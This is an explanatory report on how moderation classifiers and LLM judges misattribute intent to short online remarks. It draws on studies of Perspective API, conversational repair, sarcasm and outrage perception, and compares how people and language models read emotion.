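# Misattributed Intent When AI Systems Judge the Meaning of Short Online Remarks

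## What goes wrong when software judges what a short remark meant?

Social media platforms, news sites and forums receive more comments than people could read, so they rely on software to decide which ones to remove, hide or pass to a moderator. Much of that work is judging whether a comment is an insult, a threat or a joke, often from its words alone. One kind of software, a moderation classifier, is a model trained on labelled examples to score a text for a category such as toxicity. The other kind, an LLM judge, is a general large language model that a platform prompts with a question or a policy and asks for a verdict. Either can misattribute intent, which means assigning the speaker a purpose the speaker never had.

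The comment "Yes you are" is agreement when it answers "I think I'm next on the list", comfort when it answers "I'm not clever enough for medical school", and an insult when it answers "I'm not a liar". The last two exchanges have the same form, with one person denying something and the other contradicting the denial, so only the content of the earlier message separates the kindness from the abuse. A system that receives only the three words has to guess which conversation is more likely, however capable its model is.

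Arguments about such cases tend to run together four things that can come apart:

- the literal meaning of the words;
- speaker intent, which is what the author meant to do with the remark, such as tease, warn, insult or quote;
- the addressee's reading, which may or may not match the intent;
- the rule, which may forbid certain words, certain purposes or certain effects.

*The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru, Venkit and colleagues, 2025) includes a test sentence that shows all four: "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again". Literally, it is a conditional death threat, but the speaker almost certainly meant to complain about the washing-up. The flatmate might or might not laugh. Whether the sentence breaks a rule against threats depends on the rule's wording. ToxicBERT, a widely used open classifier, flags it as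 toxic and threatening. People who disagree about whether that flag is a mistake may be thinking of different items among the four.

### From comment to verdict

A comment goes through several steps before any action is taken on it, and each step can lose some of its context (anything outside the remark that affects its meaning).

The platform's software first extracts the text. The best-documented example of what is lost at this step comes from Perspective, a free scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and that became the standard tool for measuring toxicity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, reports that it took a short text without the sender, the target or the surrounding conversation, and scored only the first 501 characters, a limit its published documentation left out.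 Google's developer documentation does describe a field for the article or the previous comment, but *Encouraging Emotion Regulation in Social Media Conversations through Self-Reflection*, a 2023 paper on a framework that used the service, reported that Perspective did not take context into account. So "Yes you are." would have received the same score in all three conversations.

Some context was already lost when people labelled the training examples. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) points out that Perspective was trained on posts whose raters had not seen the parent comment, meaning the comment a reply responds to. In its experiments, errors were larger on posts whose interpretation depends on the parent comment.

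Perspective returned a number between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult and threat. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that would probably drive someone out of the conversation. The score therefore predicts a comment's effect on readers. It doesn't measure what the speaker meant or how the particular addressee took it, so a platform that uses the score to enforce a rule about intent is making its own inference about what the speaker meant.

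The score is hard to interpret even as a prediction about readers. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes a score of 0.7 to mean that seven in ten people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that kind of reading. They say the score did not correspond to agreement among raters, to severity or to how common toxicity is, and that Jigsaw had normalised it against a dataset split evenly between toxic and non-toxic text. Their view seems better supported because it rests on Jigsaw's own technical documentation.

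An LLM judge can answer in words or categories instead of a number. It can also use the conversation around a remark if the prompt includes it. Without that context, small features of the wording can decide the verdict. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that Claude Haiku 5.5 called the reply "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but called the same sentence not toxic when "they" replaced "you".

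The software then compares the score with a threshold. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, an older guide to a commenting system for news sites, gives 0.8 as the default. The 2023 paper on emotion regulation used 0.9, and Hartmann and colleagues cite 0.7 as a typical choice in research. A comment that scores 0.75 is therefore toxic under the 0.7 threshold but acceptable under the other two. Comments that score 0.81 and 0.99 are both flagged at the 0.8 default, and whoever acts on the flag may never learn how doubtful the judgment was.

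Platforms act on the software's judgment in different ways. In the Coral system, a commenter whose text scores above the threshold gets a warning and a chance to edit. If the revised text still scores too high, the system withholds it and sends it to a moderator, who sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment. According to TikTok's 2024 description of how it handles videos, its software sends possible violations to a safety team, or removes them automatically when confidence is high. When removal is automatic, nobody looks at the conversation. Human reviewers know only what the review screen shows. Comments below the threshold, including any veiled threats, go up and are not reviewed unless a user reports them.

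The last step is an appeal, which helps only if the second reviewer learns something the first did not know. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says that people can appeal its decisions, except where there are extreme safety concerns, and that the company restores content it removed by mistake. In one case before the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, Meta had removed one image from a carousel, a post made up of several images, and put a strike on the user's account. A second reviewer upheld the removal the same day. Meta's policy experts looked again only after the Board selected the case. This time they had access to all the images, and they restored the removed one and withdrew the strike. This is a single case about images, but an appeal over a comment can fail in the same way if the reviewer doesn't see the thread.

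### Counting the errors

To count mistakes, someone has to decide what the right answers are. Researchers usually compare the system's judgment of each comment with a reference label, which is a human verdict on that comment. In most studies, this label is the majority vote of paid raters. A false positive is a harmless remark the system flags, and a false negative is a violation it misses. The following counts are invented.

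| | Violation (reference label) | Harmless (reference label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless remarks that the system flags, here 490 of 9,800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged remarks that are real violations, here 160 of 650, or about 25%. A platform could therefore truthfully report that it leaves 95% of harmless remarks alone, even though about three of every four remarks it flags are harmless.

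The gap arises because violations are rare. If half of the 10,000 comments were violations and the system had the same error rates, it would flag 4,000 violations and 250 harmless remarks, for a precision of 94%. A test on an evenly split dataset therefore gives little idea of how often a flag is right on a live forum.

Real figures can look much like the invented ones. Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5 label a sample of about 60,000 news comments. Crowd raters had called 7.5% of them toxic. The model flagged 65% of the toxic comments and 19% of the others, so about 22% of the comments it flagged were toxic.

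Those numbers are only as reliable as the raters' labels. In that corpus, a comment counts as toxic when at least half of its raters call it toxic or very toxic. Most comments have four raters, so two votes are usually enough. The raters also saw each comment on its own. When a different group judged a subset of the replies with the parent comment in view, they called 1.2% of them toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters. Some of that gap may come from the change of raters rather than the added context. A system that matches the reference labels can therefore repeat the raters' misreadings without having them counted as errors.

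A majority vote also hides how divided people are. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that participants disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. Even when they all found a comment toxic, they differed over whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult, which is close to disagreeing about what the speaker was doing.

Misattributed intent differs from a false positive. A classifier may flag a harmless sentence because it contains a word that often appears in abuse, without judging what the writer meant. Misattributed intent can also produce a false negative, as when a system mistakes a real threat for banter.

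### Rules that mention intent, systems that do not look for it

Wang and colleagues, writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, asked whether the systems researchers build could apply platforms' rules. They compared the platforms' policies on abuse with 42 papers that introduce datasets of abusive content, published between 2016 and 2024, and 168 papers on detection algorithms, published between 2013 and early 2024. Two researchers did the coding and checked each other's work.

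Of the 42 dataset papers, 20 mentioned intent in the instructions or definitions for raters. Fifteen gave raters some context, either the surrounding conversation or information about the user or the post. Fourteen asked raters to identify the target of the abuse. Only three papers did all of these. The detection papers used context even less often. Wang and colleagues checked 168 of them for ten kinds of information beyond the plain text, including conversational context, the structure of the social network and the platform's own rules. Data about the user was the most common kind, used in 16 papers. Only two papers gave the model any information about policy. Three papers used six of the ten kinds, and none used more.

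The count for intent is generous because a paper passed if the word appeared anywhere in its guidelines. The count for context may be too strict, since many papers describe their labelling in only a few lines, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have received more context than the papers report. A larger limitation is that the survey covers only published research, not the systems platforms build in-house, and it ends before LLM judges became common. The survey's only evidence on a general language model is a demonstration rather than a test. GPT-3.5, an old model, judged a handful of examples with and without contextual cues, and its verdicts changed with the cues.

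For the policy side of their comparison, Wang and colleagues quote the rules as they stood in May 2024. One passage comes from X's *Violent and hateful entities policy* (2023), which still covers entities that "deliberately target" people or that have "systematically and intentionally promoted" hateful conduct. This is weak evidence for their point because the policy defines which organisations and individuals X bans for their record, and does not help a moderator decide what a single comment meant. The TikTok passage they quote covers content that "intends to or does attack" people, so a harmful effect is enough without intent.

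In 2024, Instagram's guidelines allowed users to share hate speech in order to challenge it and asked them to "express your intent clearly". Meta merged those guidelines into a common rulebook on 12 November that year, as its *One Set of Community Standards* explains. Meta's current *Hateful conduct* policy allows people to repeat slurs to condemn or report them, or to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way, "where the speaker's intention is clear". Where it is not, Meta may remove the content. A copy of the policy from December 2024 still required people to "clearly indicate their intent", but the current version has dropped that requirement.

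The policy does not specify who must find the intention clear. A quoted slur may plainly be a rebuke to the people in a thread but ambiguous to a reviewer or model that receives only that comment, and under this rule ambiguity is a ground for removal. So a speaker can have a comment removed because the pipeline discarded the context that made its intent clear. Whether rules should depend on intent is a separate dispute, but as long as they do, the platform needs some way to determine it.

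### What platforms use now

Perspective, the tool behind much of this evidence, stopped taking new users in February 2026 and shuts down on 31 December. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that more than 1,000 partners used it in 18 languages, almost two billion times a day, and that it let the *New York Times* triple the number of articles open to comments. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and offers no help with migration.

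Large language models are taking over the work. A reply in *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread on the support forum for the community software Discourse, points users to a triage feature built on language models. Meta is also moving moderation from people to AI systems. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta employees have called the change "a mess", though the company defends it.

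Hartmann and colleagues reviewed the likely replacements and found none that meets their requirements for a sound measuring tool. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, and the model behind it may change without the user knowing. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, models whose weights anyone can download, take the policy as part of the prompt, so a platform can include its own rule about intent, but someone still has to decide to include the earlier messages.

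There is not yet much agreed guidance on how software should judge what a short remark meant. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (1 October 2026) announced new research into how platforms should use LLMs while respecting free expression and reducing harm.

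## How do people in a conversation settle what a remark meant?

Two people who are talking find out from the reply what a remark meant, and rarely stop to agree on it. If one asks "How are you?" and the other says "Fine", the answer shows that the second speaker took the words as a question, thought the question was finished, and heard it as a routine enquiry that called for a short answer. The first speaker can learn all of this from one word and object if any of it is wrong.

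Conversation analysis studies recorded talk to learn how participants show each other, turn by turn, what they take a remark to be doing. Repair is its term for the ways people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. The sociologist Emanuel Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, used recordings of phone calls, radio phone-ins and therapy groups to argue that people can understand each other without having the same things in their heads, because ordinary conversation keeps giving them chances to notice and correct misunderstandings. Albert and de Ruiter (2018), in *Repair*, a review of this research, say that people carry on as if they had understood each other as long as nobody flags a problem.

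### Where people catch a misreading

The speaker gets the first chance to clarify a remark, within the same turn. In one of Schegloff's recordings, Marcia is telling her ex-husband Tony why their son is flying home instead of driving. She says the top of his car "was ripped off". She apparently notices that this could mean torn rather than stolen, because she adds that somebody helped themselves.

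The listener can check what the speaker meant in the next turn. Tony is still not quite sure, so he offers "Stolen", and Marcia confirms it. Most problems of understanding are settled by this point.

Listeners can only query a remark if they notice a problem with it. Someone who has confidently misread a remark answers it, and the answer reveals the misreading. The first speaker can then correct it in "third position", after the remark and the reply. In an example from Albert and de Ruiter, Helen has finished cooking and asks her daughter Claire, who is watching television, to "switch that off". Claire's response shows that she thinks Helen means the oven alarm. Helen says she meant the television, and they go on to set the table.

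Schegloff found that these third-position repairs have up to four parts, nearly always in the same order:

- an opening "no" or "oh";
- an acceptance of the reply, if the reply was an apology or an excuse ("that's okay");
- a rejection of the misreading ("I'm not criticizing");
- the repair itself, which usually begins "I mean".

Any of the parts can be missing. After the speaker explains the remark, the other person can reply again in light of that explanation, and the conversation resumes from the point where it went wrong.

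Occasionally the listener notices the misreading instead. Marty, a visiting researcher, asks the receptionist Loes whether she has a calendar, and she reaches for the one on her desk. He asks if she has one that hangs on the wall. "Oh, you want one", she says, realising that he was not asking to borrow hers. Schegloff calls this fourth-position repair and had only a handful of cases. After these positions, people have no regular way of catching a misreading, though it may surface if someone happens to return to the subject.

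In one of Schegloff's recordings, a man rang a radio phone-in during the Vietnam War. He and the host talked about both South Korea and South Vietnam, each saying "there" for whichever country he had in mind. The caller insisted that American troops were there under the United Nations, meaning Korea. The host thought he meant Vietnam, asked where he had got "that cockeyed idea" and advised him to change newspapers. By the end they were almost shouting. Neither man checked which country the other meant, because each was more ready to think the other was ill-informed or ill-tempered. Later in the programme the caller rang back with a page reference from an almanac, and the host realised what had happened and apologised. Schegloff points out that they got this second chance because of the radio show; two people who had quarrelled like that elsewhere might never have spoken again.

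Speakers also sometimes notice a misunderstanding and let it pass. In one conversation, Betty asks her sister Ann whether Ann's husband Bud had missed his golf. Ann thinks the question is about her and complains that she won't be able to go out in a boat for a long time. Betty says "Awww" and then asks about Bud again, as if for the first time. So the lack of a correction doesn't prove that the listener understood the remark.

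### A joke about parking

In *Some sources of misunderstanding in talk-in-interaction*, Schegloff (1987) used a collection of third-position repairs to study what people misunderstand. This method is useful for studying intent because the participants themselves show that a misunderstanding occurred when they stop to deal with it, so the analyst does not have to guess whether one occurred.

In one phone call, Ava and Bee, college students and old friends, are speaking for the first time in a long while. They are still asking how each other is when Ava says she wants to know whether Bee got a parking place that morning. Bee repeats, "A parking place". Ava says, "Mm hm". After a short silence Bee asks, "Where?" Ava answers that she meant any place, and that she was just kidding.

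Ava's remark looked like a request for information, but Schegloff reads it as a mock request. Bee was always complaining that she could never find parking, and by bringing this up Ava was showing that she still knew her friend well. Bee took the request seriously and tried to work out how to answer it. Ava could tell this from Bee's two questions, and could then say that she was joking.

Bee had far more context than a content moderator does. She knew Ava, she knew her own grievance about parking, and she could hear Ava's voice, with what the transcript suggests was a breath of laughter in the middle of "parking". She still misread the joke. Context makes a misreading less likely, but it took the next two turns to correct this one.

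Most repairs take much the same form whatever the misunderstanding was, but Schegloff found that "just kidding" seems to be specific to confusion over whether a remark was serious. A speaker who says it relabels the remark as a joke and drops the subject, whereas one who says "I mean" usually redoes the remark so that the other person can answer it properly.

Someone whose insult has gone down badly can falsely claim to have been joking, and if the other person accepts this, the conversation continues as though it were true. According to Albert and de Ruiter, repair only has to achieve enough apparent understanding for people to carry on. The participants therefore settle what they will treat a remark as having meant, which is good evidence of what the speaker intended but not proof.

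### Four ways of mistaking one action for another

Some of the misunderstandings in the 1987 collection are about reference, such as which roads or which house number someone meant. The others are about what the speaker was doing, and Schegloff traces these to four sources.

Bonnie makes the opposite mistake to Bee's. She overhears a mother telling her 15-year-old son, Jim, to thank her for a Christmas card. When he does, Bonnie laughs and says that she heard, treating his thanks as mere obedience. Jim has to insist that he is serious, saying "Yeah, really".

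People seem ready to hear some actions, most clearly complaints, even when the speaker was doing something else. In one phone call between two sisters who have repeatedly failed to meet, one says she'll probably see her sister one of these days, apparently to end the call. The other responds with an excuse, that she didn't have five minutes yesterday, and the first has to say that she wasn't asking her to come. In a therapy group, the therapist remarks that a boy called Al tends to pull others onto his side because he can't quite manage alone. Al's friend Roger defends him by saying "Well so do I", and the therapist replies that he isn't criticising.

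Schegloff found harmless turns that people heard as complaints, but he did not find the reverse happening in any systematic way. He leaves open whether this shows a bias towards hearing hostility, because his collection contains only misunderstandings that somebody tried to repair. A person whose complaint is taken as a pleasantry may decide not to correct the mistake, and then the case never enters the collection. Records of successful appeals against moderation decisions have a similar gap, since someone whose threat a system misclassified as banter has no reason to appeal.

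Some phrases mean one thing if the listener builds the meaning up from the words and another if the listener takes the phrase as a unit. Schegloff calls the first hearing constructive and the second composite. A caller to a suicide prevention centre, Mr Greenberg, has been complaining about a woman at a clinic. The staff member says, "Well, what are you going to do, Mr. Greenberg." This was a question about his plans, but he hears it as a verbal shrug, agrees that it's true, and says that charity patients have to take what they get. In another case, a radio host asks a woman who has become frightened of driving over bridges what she is afraid of. She says she doesn't know, apparently having heard the question as a suggestion that there is nothing to fear.

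Both callers had just described a problem, and both chose the interpretation that dismissed it. Schegloff wonders whether listeners choose the more dismissive interpretation, "a kind of mechanism for paranoia", but he has too few cases to say.

People who owe a serious answer sometimes joke first by pretending to misunderstand the question. Ken, a teenager in a therapy group, has received a school notice that his work is unsatisfactory. When the therapist asks what he is going to do about it, Ken says he will give it to his parents to sign. The therapist starts to explain that he didn't mean the notice, and Ken laughs. The joke depends on a straight face, so nothing in Ken's sentence gives it away. Someone who read the sentence on its own would take it as a sincere statement about paperwork.

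### The overhearer's problem

Unlike the people in these recordings, some listeners hear remarks that weren't meant for them. Schegloff considers what happens to these listeners in *On some questions and ambiguities in conversation*, a 1972 lecture, mostly about two words, that was published as a book chapter in 1984.

A high school student calls a radio show to describe an argument with his history teacher about American foreign policy. The student thinks the purpose of a government is to do what is best for the country. He says his teacher thinks governments should do what is right, and the host says, "For whom."

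This could be a question asking the student to explain the teacher's view, or an objection to that view, which the host offers in agreement with the student to support his side of the argument. The student takes it as a question and begins, "Well he says", which shows the host that the student has misread the remark. The host interrupts with "By what standard", which nearly repeats the remark and gives the student another chance to understand it. This time the student sees the point and says that it is exactly what he means.

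Schegloff explains the ambiguity of "For whom" by the words' place in the conversation. The student's story has just reached a possible end, where a listener may either ask for more or show that he has understood. A short question is an obvious way to ask for more. But the story has been alternating between the student's position and the teacher's, and the teacher's came last, so the next line in the argument belongs to the student's side. The listener could therefore be saying "For whom" to ask for more, or to show that he has understood by supplying the student's next line.

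The case is unusual because the participants themselves ran into both meanings. Schegloff contrasts this with theoretical ambiguity, which scholars generate by imagining different scenarios in which the same sentence would mean different things. Most of these ambiguities never come up in real conversation, because people hear a remark in one situation, at one point in the talk. Speakers also fit what they say to what a particular listener knows. Someone who overhears only part of the conversation lacks that knowledge and finds ambiguities that did not exist for the participants. Schegloff calls this the "overhearer's problem". It can affect even someone who hears every word but doesn't know what the talk is about.

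The three conversations containing "Yes you are" were produced by this procedure. Nobody in them would wonder whether the words were comfort or an insult. The ambiguity appears when someone takes the remark out of its conversation, as a platform does when it sends a classifier the comment alone. Schegloff doubted that findings about theoretical ambiguity tell us much about natural talk, but moderation classifiers routinely face such ambiguity.

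An overhearer can also miss the point without noticing any ambiguity. The lecture includes a phone call in which Jack wants to invite Judy somewhere but learns that she is going out to dinner. He tells her to get her clothes on, get out and "collect some of that free food". These are grammatically orders, but Jack is using them as a friendly way of saying goodbye, and when Judy says "Okay then" she agrees to hang up. Schegloff argues that analyzing the sentences one at a time would never reveal this.

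The lecture supports its argument with close readings of a few exchanges. It doesn't measure how often overhearers misunderstand a remark, which would require experiments.

### How often people check

In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) counted one kind of repair, the kind a listener starts. They filmed informal conversation among families and friends in 12 languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Lao, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. They took ten-minute segments from as many interactions as they could, so that a few people would not dominate the sample. In 48.5 hours of conversation they found 2,053 cases, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

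In every language people relied on three formats, which made up 92% of cases on average:

| Format | Example | What it tells the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | Something went wrong, but not what |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | Which part needs clearing up |
| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | What the listener thinks the speaker said, for the speaker to confirm or reject |

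People tended to ask for clarification in the most specific way they could. The estimated chance of an open request was 39% in ordinary conditions and 78% when there was noise during the remark, perhaps because the listener had not caught enough to ask anything more precise. If the first attempt failed, the next was usually more specific. Checking was also quick, since the query and the fix together were on average about as long as the original remark.

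The figure of 1.4 minutes doesn't measure how often listeners misattribute intent. It includes mishearings and lost names, and it leaves out third-position repairs, where the listener didn't realize anything was wrong. Still, even these people, who knew each other well and were talking in person, often asked for clarification.

### Repair in typed conversation

Typed conversation also has repair, but some of it is invisible. Meredith and Stokoe (2014), in *Repair*, compared one-to-one Facebook chat with speech and concluded that chat is an adaptation of spoken conversation rather than something quite separate. Four people recorded their screens during 75 conversations, so the researchers could watch at least one person in each conversation composing messages.

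Most corrections that both people could see fixed typing errors. When writers changed the purpose or tone of a message, they did it before pressing send. One writer, Isla, replaced a smiley with a wink in one chat. In another, with a friend who had been out drinking, she typed a question about where he had been and a jibe that he probably couldn't remember a thing, then deleted both and sent "oh dear". He would have heard the false start in speech, but in chat he saw only the final version, as would anyone who reviewed the message later.

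The order of messages is less reliable as well. Schönfeldt and Golato (2003), in *Repair in chats*, studied a German web chat, where several conversations can run at once and messages appear in the order the server receives them. Someone who spots a mistake in their own message may start typing a correction immediately, but a reply can still appear first. In one case a woman announced that she was moving into her own flat, and almost 100 other lines appeared before she tried again to get a response from the person she was telling. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in private chat. In Meredith and Stokoe's data, a man typed "ew" for "new", and his friend's next message arrived before his correction did. The correction comes third in the log, where a third-position repair would be, but it doesn't respond to her message.

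Susan Herring argued in 1999 that online discussion encourages new ways of managing turns, such as conventional minimal responses like "Haha", according to *Sharing as a conversational turn in digital interaction* (2018). The paper also describes a later study by Bou-Franch and colleagues, who found that YouTube discussions with many participants contained enough paired turns and linking devices for people to interact. But a "Haha" several lines below a remark may be the only sign that the group took it as a joke, and the layout may not show a moderator which remark the "Haha" belongs to.

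None of this shows how often people in text conversations correct a misread joke or threat. Meredith and Stokoe focused on repairs that writers make to their own messages unprompted, and set aside those that the reader starts.

### What moderation software lacks

A model has no replies to use when the platform screens a comment before publishing it, or screens it later but gives the model only the comment. It then has no equivalent of Bee's "Where?" to show how the person addressed took the remark, and no way to request clarification with a "Huh?" A classifier's verdict is a bit like a restricted offer because it proposes a reading, but nobody asks the speaker to confirm that reading before the platform acts.

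The speaker is badly placed to correct the judgement afterwards. Schegloff observes that people can carry out a third-position repair only if they understand the response well enough to see that it rests on a misreading, and what that misreading is. In his example, a man whose driving licence has been suspended rings a phone-in for advice and mentions that he works in a driving school. The host assumes he is an instructor and asks what he does there. The caller doesn't understand why the host is asking, so he says "Excuse me?" and then asks what the host means. He explains that he isn't an instructor yet only after the host spells out his puzzlement.

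A notice that a comment broke the harassment rule puts the commenter in much the same position. The system may have mistaken a quotation for an endorsement or a joke for a threat, or it may have reacted to a single word, and the commenter can't tell which to address. Appeals and prompts to edit a comment give the commenter some chance to clarify, but they happen outside the conversation and usually without the person the remark was meant for.

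A platform that automatically removes a comment also has more power than the person who wrote it. Schegloff begins the 1987 paper with research on misunderstandings between unequal parties, such as a teacher and a child or a social worker and a client. The stronger party can enforce its reading, often without learning that it misunderstood.

The comparison has limits. Schegloff says his 1987 examples are neither exhaustive nor representative, so they cannot show how often people mistake jokes for serious remarks, or whether this is more common than the other errors. Most of the evidence comes from speech. Schegloff also warns that his account is of conversation and may not hold for other kinds of talk, citing research that found no third-position repair in job interviews. Even institutions staffed entirely by people can take away the chance to correct a misreading.

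The recordings of families and friends are also a poor guide to a hostile comment thread, where people may misread each other on purpose. Ken pretended to misunderstand for a laugh, and someone in an argument can do it to make an opponent look bad. A reply is weaker evidence of what the first speaker meant when the person replying has a reason to misread the remark.

Overhearers are also harder to identify in public posts than in phone calls, where it is clear whom a remark is for. A comment on a news site may reply to one person but be written for everyone else reading, and those readers are not overhearers in Schegloff's sense. They also differ in what they know and how they take the comment. If a friend replies "haha" to an apparent threat, the reply shows how the friend took it but not how a stranger did, and the stranger may not reply at all.

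## How well do outsiders read intent from text alone?

To measure how often outsiders misread remarks, researchers need the writers' own accounts of what they meant. Moderation datasets rarely include these accounts, but psychologists and language researchers have collected them for sarcasm, anger and other things people convey in short messages. They have then compared the accounts with how strangers, and more recently language models, interpreted the same words.

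### Hearing every word is not enough

Schober and Clark (1989), in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers*, tested how much less an overhearer understands than the person being addressed. One person described a set of unfamiliar figures so that a partner could put them in the right order, and the pair repeated the task over several rounds. Other people then tried to arrange the same figures by listening to the conversation. Those who heard the whole conversation made more mistakes than the partner, and those who started listening at the third round did even worse. By then the pair had settled on short names for the figures, which meant little to a newcomer.

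Schober and Clark concluded that people in a conversation build their understanding together, and that an overhearer receives only the result. In their study, the speaker's partner could interrupt to ask which figure the speaker meant, but the overhearers had to keep up with a conversation paced for someone else.

In later experiments of this type, overhearers did worse than the original partners but much better than chance. Clark and Schaefer found in 1987 that overhearers could often work out what two people were talking about even when the pair tried to hide it. These tasks have a correct answer and involve no teasing or threats. They measure whether an outsider can tell what a speaker is referring to, which may be easier than telling what the speaker intends.

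### Sarcasm by email and by voice

In *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005), students sent a partner short statements, some serious and some sarcastic, either by email or as a voice recording, and predicted how often the partner would recognise the tone. The senders expected a success rate of about 78% in both cases. Listeners recognised the tone about 73% of the time, while email readers did so about 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

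These readers were the intended recipients of the messages, so being outsiders does not explain their low score. The statements were hard to read by design, because each could be either sincere or sarcastic. Most messages give readers more to go on, so the score does not mean that people misread almost half of their email.

Senders' overconfidence matters as much as readers' errors. In five experiments, Kruger and Epley's team traced this overconfidence to the difficulty of setting aside one's own point of view. Writers who mean a sentence sarcastically hear it that way in their heads and find it hard to imagine how it sounds to anyone else. This is a problem for a rule like Meta's, which protects a quoted slur only where the speaker's intention is clear, because speakers are badly placed to judge whether they have made it clear.

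### Authors who label their own tweets

Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, moved the comparison to real posts. They asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had already posted. Users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and restate its message plainly, to discourage them from carelessly relabelling an old tweet to suit the survey. A linguist rejected tweets whose explanations were unclear. The final collection had 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets.

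Some of the explanations show how little a tweet's wording can reveal about its intent. One tweet thanks somebody for being "so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings" and adds that they did not disappoint. The person who wrote it had been to a book signing where the book's author accused them, in front of a large audience, of lying about leaving for Singapore straight afterwards. Another tweet, which says that someone "still made 5 grand", is a joke about a gambler who cashed out early and missed winning 295,000. A stranger could easily read the first tweet as a fan's thanks and the second as congratulations.

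Three paid raters then judged each of 459 tweets, and their majority vote counted as the outsiders' reading. An earlier paper by the same pair, *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019), uses "intended sarcasm" for what the author meant and "perceived sarcasm" for what an audience member sees.

| | Raters read it as sarcastic | Raters read it as sincere | Total |
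|---|---|---|---|
| Author meant it sarcastically | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| Total | 111 | 348 | 459 |

The raters missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets (26 of 87) and saw sarcasm in 13% of the tweets whose authors intended none (50 of 372). Because there were many more tweets of the second kind, these false positives made up 45% of everything the raters called sarcastic. Overall, the raters' verdicts matched the authors' 83% of the time, compared with 81% if they had called every tweet sincere.

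The survey's design also helped the raters, because respondents were asked for one sarcastic tweet in every four. If sarcasm is rarer than that on the platform, strangers there will be wrong about a larger share of the tweets they judge sarcastic.

The raters also did not agree much with each other. Each pair scored between 0.36 and 0.39 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Oprea and Magdy chose raters of the same gender and country to reduce differences in what people count as sarcasm, so a more varied group might have disagreed more.

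An author's account is also imperfect evidence of intent. People misremember, and a commenter facing a penalty has a reason to call an insult a joke. The volunteers had little to gain by lying about an old tweet, but they picked their own examples and may have picked ones they thought were good.

The researchers also tested sarcasm detectors against the labels people gave their own tweets, using the F-score, which combines precision with the share of sarcastic tweets found. The raters scored 0.616 and the best detector 0.364. These detectors predate large language models, so their scores don't show how well current systems perform. The same type of detector scored 0.874 on an older dataset, which counted a tweet as sarcastic if it had a hashtag such as #sarcasm. None of the tweets in iSarcasm had one. People may add the tag when they expect to be misunderstood, and a tweet can contain it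 without being sarcastic, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!". A system can therefore do well on a test labelled by hashtags and still be poor at recognising sarcasm that has no hashtag.

### Do strangers lean towards hostility?

Schegloff's collection of repairs left open whether listeners are biased towards hearing hostility. A survey can test this by asking every author, including those who never objected to being misread. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*, Brady and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how much outrage they felt when they posted, then asked observers to judge the users' outrage from the messages.

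The observers consistently inferred more outrage than the writers reported feeling. The gap was larger among observers who used social media more to learn about politics, so experience of political argument online did not seem to make people better at reading it. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to think whole groups were angrier and more extreme.

The gap may also arise because people sometimes write angry posts without feeling very angry, to show loyalty to a cause or to get attention. An observer who infers strong outrage from such a post is wrong about the feeling but may be right about what the writer meant to display. The study is therefore better evidence that strangers overestimate hostile emotion than that they mistake harmless remarks for attacks. If paid raters have the same tendency, their labels will reflect it, and a moderation classifier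 trained on them will learn it.

### People compared with language models

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, tested how well people and language models could identify the emotions expressed in social media posts. They recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who supplied 729 of their own recent posts and marked which of 27 emotions, or "neutral", each one expressed. Six strangers then labelled a screenshot of each post. Three matched the post's author in age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models received the same screenshots and nearly the same instructions. The researchers took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the post author's labels.

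| Readers | Precision | Share of the author's emotions found | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

These figures are averages across the emotions. The models did better overall only because they found more of the emotions the authors had reported. When they attributed an emotion to an author, they were no more likely to be right than people similar to the author were. The accuracy of those attributions is the relevant measure for misattributed intent, in which the reader supplies something the author did not put there.

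Majority voting may also explain part of the models' lead. The models agreed with each other more than the people did, so more of their labels would have passed a majority vote. But their average precision was 0.38, which means the author had not reported most of the emotions the models agreed on.

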